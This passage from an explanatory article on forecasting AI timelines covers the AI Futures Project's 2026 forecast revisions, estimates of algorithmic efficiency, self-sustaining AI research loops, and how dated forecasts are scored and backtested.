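
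| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Kwa's lowest value) | 4.5× | End of 2028 |
| 3.0 | 20× | End of 2031 |
| 4.2 (Kwa's highest value) | 67× | Spring 2034 |

Kwa's full simulations give a median of late 2032 for 99% automation. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In his simulations, only slow automation combined with steeply diminishing returns gave later dates.

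The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Kwa describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. He also assumes that automation follows an S-shaped curve, partly because that is the simplest choice, and the last few per cent of tasks might be much harder to automate than the curve implies. The result shows that the AI Futures Project's dates don't depend on the model's complexity, but it is only a partial replication because Kwa started from the same model. He would like to backtest his version on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably impossible because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

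### The updates of 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The December post had given Lifland's earlier median as mid-2032. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

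Assuming a steady trend gives a rough estimate of how much each revision mattered. The best 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours, and three years of work is about 6,000 hours, so twelve doublings remained. Those would take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and saves another six months. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three quarters of the estimated change. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about 18 months, partly because his curve already had doublings getting shorter over time.

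Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess than his faster trend. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, he had a good reason to think that a shorter horizon would be enough. But he had also raised his estimate of the trend because of the same model, and no formula converts an impression of usefulness into a required horizon. Impressions also explain part of the gap between the two forecasters. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, apart from the forecasting model's inputs, the biggest difference was probably that fast progress in coding agents felt to Kokotajlo like a path to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028.

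By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way to set the requirement. It wasn't clear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

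Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows changes one of his estimates.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
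| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The forecast depends much less on the needed uplift than the older method's forecast did on the needed horizon. Raising the needed uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's value, adds only four months. The method's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's result, as something like a lower bound, while an internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4. He bases his estimate of the growth rate partly on a comparison between that survey and one from seven months earlier, which had a median of 1.25. But the earlier survey sampled a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the two surveys used different kinds of average. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, although this would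 distort the growth rate only if the bias had changed between the surveys.

The project's other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Because the method ties revenue to capability instead of the calendar, the forecast date can change if data-centre growth slows or research speeds up. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers. The project expected revenue growth to slow soon, so it entered a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

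All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and the methods share one model of how research speeds up. The project's members admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift estimates for the full model.

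The new forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, putting the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's results for him were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

The August forecasts also newly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters hadn't settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, and some had assumed they weren't doing so. The chance that an automated coder will actually exist by a given date therefore also depends on the chance of a slowdown. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before January 2030, Halstead's 60% would become 45%.

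## Whether the methods' assumptions hold for progress in software

Forecasters developed objective trees, trend extrapolation and cost curves mostly for hardware such as aircraft, weapons and chips. AI runs on hardware, but much of its progress comes from better algorithms and training data. Six of the methods' assumptions work reasonably well for hardware but are less reliable for software.

| Assumption | Method that relies on it most | How far it holds for AI |
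|---|---|---|
| Performance has a physical measure with a long record | Trend extrapolation | It holds for chips and power but not for capability |
| Outsiders can see the inputs | Models of computing power and research effort | Industry totals are visible, but most recent training runs are not |
| Improvement is gradual | Trend extrapolation | Overall scores rise fairly smoothly, but a single invention can bring a large jump |
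| Costs fall as production grows | Wright's law | It suits chips, but software has no obvious equivalent of production |
| Performance has a known limit | S-shaped curves | Some components have one, but nobody knows the limit for AI as a whole |
| Years pass between invention and use | Objective trees and expert panels that start from a prototype | The lag can be very short, especially inside the company that built the system |

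AI capability has no fixed unit like kilometres per hour, so researchers have to build a scale from tests that keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats a model's ability as a single number, which sometimes misleads. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their number predicted at fixing software bugs, and several did worse on a test involving images. A milestone may depend on a skill that is improving faster or slower than the average.

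Wright's law needs a count of units produced. A developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much anyone has learnt. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. But competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms all contributed, and a forecaster would have to project each separately.

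An engineer who fits an S-shaped curve to engine efficiency can take the ceiling from physics. Some parts of AI training have ceilings too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so further work can at most double it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

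The lag between invention and use gave planners time. Someone who saw a prototype engine could estimate when it would enter use by adding the usual years for testing and manufacture. Software needs no factory, so a company can use a new capability internally almost at once. Slower steps, such as settling who is liable for mistakes, delay the capability's effect on society but not the capability itself.

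### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The simpler one is to choose a level of performance, find the least training computation that any model has needed to reach it, and see how fast this minimum falls. If it falls from C₁ to C₂ in *t* years, the yearly gain is

(C₁/C₂)^(1/*t*).

Suppose training bookkeeping software to 95% accuracy took 25 times as much computation in 2024 as in 2026. The efficiency gain is then 25^(1/2), or fivefold, per year.

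This method becomes erratic when the models are close together in time. Anson Ho gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

The other approach fits an equation that relates performance to computation and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and others, used it and found a gain of about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false, since some developers have better algorithms and data than others.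 If the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, the equation can't easily separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

Missing data adds to the uncertainty. Costa warns against treating the gaps in public records of training computation as random, because disclosure depends on the developer and has changed over time.

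The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls once some model has it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. The yearly gain varied from 2× at one performance level to 30,000× at another. The median was 16×, and a weighted average of the logarithms gave 57×. The "60×" in the title depends heavily on the level that showed 30,000×, since the same weights give 25× without it.

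A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that its estimate was inflated by two models that had used an unusual amount of computation to make up for poor methods. Removing both left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remained. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training computation with computation at run time. The critic's own forecast for the following year still implied a gain of about 13× at one performance level, which the author also thought quite likely.

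| Estimate | What it covers | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of using open models, after removing hardware savings | 3× | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI's best guess | Catch-up, including some later training | 20× | 2× to 200× |

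Some of the ranges come from statistical fits and others from judgement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the close agreement between three estimates, which give halving times of six to eight months. But one is for training computation, another is for the price of using models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

A catch-up rate is unsuitable for forecasting when a capability will first appear. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation, but this required the original to exist already. A catch-up rate is more useful for forecasting when a second company, or a much poorer one, could reach the milestone.

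The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. In the previous section's invented case, effective compute had to grow 200,000-fold and the computation in the largest training run grew fivefold a year. The wait was 4.5 years with efficiency tripling each year. It would be 3.1 years at Ho's rate of 10× a year, and from 2.2 to 5.3 years across his range.

### Gains that depend on scale

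If software efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms aren't that different. One explanation he considers is better data, since developers now filter text heavily, write synthetic examples and spend billions of dollars on training material. Another is that some inventions save more computation in larger training runs.

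Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the computation needed by less than 2×. The gains also overlapped. The total measured gain was 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the modern design.

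They then trained models of different sizes using the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. They extended both curves to the amount of computation developers used in 2023, which gave the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
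|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | About 3,360× | |

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the gain over the same period at 22,000×, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data may account for some of it.

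Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore be the growing benefit of old inventions as training runs get bigger. The modern models that Gundlach and colleagues studied gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at 2×. The 63% assumes that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. If it only doubled each year, the gain would be about 27%, and if it stopped growing, the gain would be zero. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency grows at a fixed yearly rate would give too early a date in any scenario where chips run short.

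This also affects the assumption of gradual improvement, because one design change, the Transformer, provided 72% of the logarithmic gain. Yet the best models' combined scores rose in a nearly straight line in Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, probably because steady growth in spending on computation spread the Transformer's benefit over several years. If so, the smooth trend is a poor guide to what would happen if spending slowed or someone found another design that brought as large an improvement.

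The evidence for scale dependence is still thin. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results to about 100,000 times the computation of the largest LSTM run. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data quality by experiment, and they covered no inventions after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for scale-dependent gains in some of its fits and found them negligible, though it compared published models and ran no controlled experiments. Ho, writing in early 2026, adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale does.

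### Gains after pre-training

Developers keep improving a model after pre-training by training it on problems with checkable answers, connecting it to tools such as a calculator or a web browser, and letting it reason for longer before it answers. These gains appear as an unexplained jump on a chart of performance against pre-training computation.

The developer of the invented bookkeeping software might add a program that checks whether the accounts balance and lets the model try again when they don't. Accuracy could rise from 95% to 99% while the recorded training computation stayed the same. Part of the gain would come from extra computation when the software runs, because every retry uses more.

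Ho's article gives several rough estimates of these gains. Individual techniques are usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. Early reasoning models gained about 10× on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal, unexplained figure of 3× a year. Developers publish too little about the computation they use after pre-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

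A forecaster also has to decide whether such a gain will happen once or recur. In the invented case, where effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a single 10× gain brings the milestone forward by ten months, while an extra 3× every year brings it forward by sixteen months. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training data was probably a one-time boost, but that AI systems may help produce more of the material for later training.

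### Whether AI research has begun to feed itself

The AI Futures Project's model assumes that AI speeds up the research that improves it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if developers got no more chips, staff or other outside resources. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

The answer depends on three links in the loop. Suppose a new model scores one point more on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

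1. The better model raises research effort by some percentage, *x*.
2. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, so an extra 1% of effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
3. Higher efficiency raises the next model's score, by about 0.065 points for each 1%.

The original point therefore leads to a further 0.065 × *x* points. Progress keeps accelerating if this is more than one point, which requires *x* to be above about 15%.

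To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models released since February 2025, whose scores differ by 16 points. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Meeting the 15% threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

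The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had grown by a quarter over the first eight points, then risen to four times its starting level over the last eight, the figure for the last eight would be nearly 16%, just above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the disputed estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for other growth rates, with the rest of Cunningham and colleagues' numbers unchanged.

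| Yearly efficiency gain due to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.7× (half of the logarithmic gain, if larger training runs produced the rest) | About 31% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 7% |

At 10× a year, the estimate of 9% would already be enough. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means each unit achieved less, which raises the threshold again. Ho weighs the same two corrections. Because of the need for larger training runs, he now thinks a runaway acceleration in software is less likely than before, but he doesn't rule it out.

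A strong loop could also stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%, and no improvement to that process can lower the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, with AI helping most where results are easy to check. Coding and mathematics milestones could then arrive earlier, while the dates for less tidy work, such as settling ambiguous items in a company's accounts, barely changed.

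Delay also affects how fast AI research accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop by how much a better AI helps research, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to speed up research. If each cycle makes research 10% faster, research becomes 21% faster in a year with six-month cycles and 77% faster with two-month cycles. Time spent training and testing a new model can therefore limit the acceleration even when the model is a very good researcher.

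People who expect faster change point to what AI already does inside AI companies. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks lasting a few hours, which is within the best systems' time horizons. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared AI and human choices of the next step in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a smaller change at OpenAI, where contributors to its Codex tool merged very-high-effort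 code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

These figures show that researchers are using AI far more, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is more useful to a forecaster. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, though, because the company's chips and staff were growing too. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with real research tasks at OpenAI is evidence against such a loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges it too early to tell, partly because Mythos is one data point and may be strong because of an unusually large training run.

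### What remains physical

The older methods suit chips, power stations and data centres well because these have physical units, long records and construction times that outsiders can check. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the computation used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

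An objective tree works for a data centre because the site needs permission, a power connection and chips, and opens when the last of these arrives. The tree also shows where a plan could fail. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecaster can use Wright's law or Farmer and Lafond's error formula for the cost of chips.

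These physical limits also affect software progress, because it depends on experiments that need chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of its products and most of the rest for experiments. If AI systems propose ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas must wait to be tested. Nobody has established how far better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate this from changes in wages and computing costs, but their results were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues also note that an invention that helps only in large training runs may look useless in a small test.

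The physical part of a forecast is also much less uncertain than the software part. In the invented case, slowing the growth of training computation from fivefold to fourfold a year lengthens the wait by about five months. Lowering efficiency growth from 50× to 2×, the two ends of Ho's range, lengthens it by just over three years. Better data on software would therefore help forecasters more than better data on chips, but the companies mostly keep their software data private.

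### When a capability exists but nobody outside can see it

Withholding a finished system delays the date on which outsiders learn of the capability, while pausing training delays the capability itself. Suppose a company's software can first do a firm's bookkeeping in March 2029, but the company keeps it private until January 2030 because of safety concerns. A forecast of when the capability exists should resolve in March, but a question that requires a public announcement would resolve ten months later. If the company had instead paused training for ten months before the software could do this work, both dates would have been later.

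One company's pause doesn't necessarily delay the field by as much. If a rival would have reached the milestone in September 2029, a one-year pause by the leader delays the first arrival by only six months, from March to September. Forecasters therefore have to consider how many companies are close behind and whether they would pause too. Governments can also intervene. Cunningham and colleagues take the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, as a reason to give political barriers more weight.

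Withholding models can distort a trend as well as a single date, because most charts plot models by release date. A constant delay moves the line later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best private model doubles every four months, and over two years the delay before release grows from two months to eight. The models released in that period represent only eighteen months of private progress, or 4.5 doublings, so outsiders would measure a doubling time of 5.3 months. If the company then released everything it had, outsiders would see a sudden jump.

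A developer can also use a withheld model for research, so progress toward later milestones may continue at full speed while nothing new appears in the public record. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research, and they want companies to track this in a standard format that they could share if necessary. They expect individual companies to resist because of competition and the risk of regulation, so they suggest an agreement arranged by the industry or by governments.

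## How dated forecasts are scored

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by 2029 isn't necessarily wrong if it arrives in 2031, because about three in ten such forecasts should miss. To compare forecasters over many cases, people use scoring rules, formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a number. For all the scores below, lower is better.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, publish cumulative probabilities for the same milestone at the start of 2026, and the milestone arrives in 2028.

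| By the end of | A | B | Arrived yet? | A's squared error | B's squared error | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 2027 | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2029 | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| 2030 | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.50 |

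### Three scoring rules

The Brier score grades a single yes-or-no question. If *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.64 on whether the milestone would arrive by the end of 2028. The Brier score is lower when probabilities are closer to what happened. Because it squares each error, one large miss raises it more than several small ones with the same total error.

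Squaring also makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 30% and says 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 10% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30. If the score were the plain gap between *p* and *o*, saying 30% would score 0.42 on average and saying 0% would score only 0.30, so forecasters would gain by exaggerating.

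The logarithmic score is

−ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a curve of dates, that is the probability of arrival in the right period. A gave 2028 a probability of 20% (50 minus 30) and B gave it 10%, so they score 1.61 and 2.30. This score rewards putting a lot of probability on the right year and ignores how the forecaster spread the rest. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%.

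The ranked probability score grades the whole curve. It is the sum over all the dates of

(*F* − *O*)²,

where *F* is the cumulative probability at each date, and *O* is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. It rewards a curve that rises close to the true date, and gives partial credit for near misses. A's total is 0.48 and B's is 1.50. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) uses this plain sum. Sports forecasters often divide it by the number of categories minus one, as in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026). Here there are six categories, the five years and "later or never", so the scores become 0.10 and 0.30. With a continuous curve, the sum becomes an area, and the score is in units of time.

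All three rules are proper, so a perfect forecast gets the best average score under each of them. But *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), which argues against the ranked probability score, notes that proper scores often rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose forecaster C gave 2028 a 25% chance and put the other 75% after 2030. C beats A on the logarithmic score, 1.39 to 1.61, but does much worse on the ranked probability score, 1.69 to 0.48. For AI milestones the ranked probability score is usually the better choice, because a date that is wrong by one year harms a planner less than one that is wrong by ten.

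### Calibration and telling events apart

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. When forecasts are probability distributions over dates, about half the milestones should arrive before the forecaster's median date, and about 80% should fall inside the 80% intervals. Calibration does not measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

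Suppose 30 of 100 milestones arrive by their deadlines. The first forecaster in the table gives each one a 30% chance. The other two rate the same 40 milestones as more likely than the rest, and 24 of those 40 arrive on time, as do 6 of the other 60.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Ability to tell events apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% for the 40 and 10% for the rest | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
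| Says 80% for the 40 and 20% for the rest | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 |

The last forecaster has the worst calibration but is far more useful than the first. For similar reasons, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that judging by calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

The table uses a standard way of splitting the Brier score, which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) apply to AI systems in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*:

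Brier score = calibration error − ability to tell events apart + uncertainty.

The analyst finds the calibration error by grouping similar forecasts, squaring the gap between each group's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, and averaging the results. The second term, called refinement, measures how far the groups' shares differ from the overall share. Uncertainty equals *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the overall share, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018). But it was worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't (refinement of 0.067 against 0.076), so its Brier score was worse, at 0.155 against 0.149.

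Differences this small take many questions to detect. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% and one who always says 60% must answer about 340 independent questions before the expected gap between their scores is twice its typical random error. No forecaster of major AI milestones has nearly that many resolved forecasts.

### Scoring while milestones are still outstanding

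At the end of 2027, B was well ahead of A, 0.0125 to 0.10. Until a milestone arrives, every date that passes counts as a "no", so whoever gave the lower probabilities leads. Even if A's probabilities were exactly right, there was a 70% chance that the milestone would still be outstanding at the end of 2027 and B would be ahead, although A had the better expected score by then, 0.30 against 0.34. Early arrivals would offset this advantage over hundreds of unrelated milestones, but they may not over a handful of AI milestones.

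Scoring only the milestones that have arrived avoids the problem but creates the opposite bias. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared forecasters whose faults were known. When they scored only the 21% of products that had failed within four months, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too early beat one who had the same information and used it correctly.

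Their remedy is to choose a cut-off date and score every case on the probabilities up to that date, whether or not the event has happened. This score remains proper. It also works for events that may never happen, because it doesn't depend on how A divides the last 20% between "after 2030" and "never". A forecaster who gives only a median date can also be scored fairly this way, but one who gives only an average date can't, because the average depends on very late dates that nobody has observed yet.

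The cut-off can still decide which of two flawed forecasters scores better. In the simulation, one forecaster knew more than the other but systematically expected failures too late. That forecaster scored better than the other with a six-month cut-off and worse with a twelve-month one. Jonkers (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, found that when questions have different cut-offs, some common scores, those whose weights depend on the forecast itself, can reverse the ranking.

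The timing of rewards can also distort forecasts. On Metaculus, a forecaster who expects an event soon collects points as soon as it happens, while one who expects it not to happen must wait for the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that forecasters who prefer rewards sooner do best by exaggerating the chance that an event will happen early, even when the score is proper. They also compared 775 Metaculus events with a scheduled date, such as elections, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, about 23% of the scheduled events happened but only 17% of the unscheduled ones. The difference remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' predictions for the two kinds of event and balanced the topics.

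Some of the gap may arise because people overestimate change, whatever the rewards. Hoga and Lehmann doubt this because, on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, the forecasts were too low. In their fitted model, an event with a true chance of 30% gets a forecast of 32.9% if it is scheduled and 36.4% if it isn't. For impatience to explain the whole gap, their theory requires forecasters to value an early reward at least 17% more than one at the deadline, which is a strong preference given that the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Their preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and give no reward until then, which counters impatience whether or not it explains the whole gap.

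### Backtesting and its traps

A backtest scores the forecasts a method would have made from past data, so there is no need to wait for the forecast dates to arrive. The test is fair only if the method is given no information that people lacked at the time.

The first way a backtest can mislead is by using data that was revised after the forecast date. Researchers at Google reported that an AI-built model beat the American health authorities' combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions for 2024/25 by 11%. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) traced nearly all of that lead to revisions, because the official forecasters had worked from preliminary counts while the model had the corrected ones. The two did equally well where the latest count had changed by no more than 1%, but the model led by 31% where it had changed by more than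 a quarter. A revised version of the model later ranked first in live forecasting, so the method may well be good, but the backtest wasn't evidence of that. Someone forecasting AI progress who backtests from January 2026 with METR's corrected time horizons makes the same mistake, because METR didn't correct them until March.

Hindsight can also bias a backtest through the choice of curve. If a tester tries eight curves and each has a one-in-five chance of landing within six months of the right date by luck, the chance that at least one does is 83%, assuming their errors are independent. The choice of measure raises the same problem. Kwa and colleagues published METR's time horizon in 2025, so a backtest that starts in 2022 relies on a measure that nobody had then and that became popular partly because its trend was so neat. Testers can reduce this problem by committing to a written method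 before they look at the later data.

Overlapping tests may also provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. A tester with data from the end of 2018 to the end of 2025 can make five three-year forecasts, starting a year apart, but only two three-year periods fit into those seven years without overlapping. An unusual jump in 2023 would affect three of the five results.

When the method being tested is an AI system, even the list of questions can reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A 2025 test could include it only because she had already died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Testers can prevent this by using only questions whose answers would be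 known by the test date whatever the outcome. Search engines also leak later knowledge. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic.

### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. For a yes-or-no question, the usual baseline is how often similar events happened in the past. About 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved "yes", so forecasting 29% every time would have scored 0.207. The best AI system scored 0.134, an improvement of 35%. A forecaster could have used almost the same baseline in advance, because the share of Metaculus questions that resolve "yes" has long been about 30%.

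One baseline for a milestone's date assumes a constant chance of arrival each year. If a fifth of the outstanding milestones on a list have arrived in a typical year, the baseline gives 20% by the end of 2026, 36% by the end of 2027, and 67% by the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Ranked probability score, if the milestone arrives in 2028 | If it arrives after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| 20% chance each year | 0.71 | 1.21 |
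| 50% at every date | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.30 |

B scores worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% for every date if the milestone arrives in 2028, and A does if it arrives after 2030. One milestone therefore isn't enough to tell whether A or B is the better forecaster.

A trend extrapolation should also have to beat the assumption that the latest value will stay the same, and a model with 33 parameters should have to beat a straight line fitted to the same data. To add anything, a panel of experts has to be more accurate than the Metaculus forecast that was freely available on the day the panel answered.

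### Questions that are hard to score

A vague criterion can change the winner. Suppose one judge dates the milestone to 2028 and a stricter judge dates it to 2030. With the 2030 date, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.50, so B wins. Organisers can cancel a question that nobody can settle, and Metaculus has done so with about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Even a clear question can become unanswerable if its data source disappears, as one of theirs did when a US government shutdown stopped data collection.

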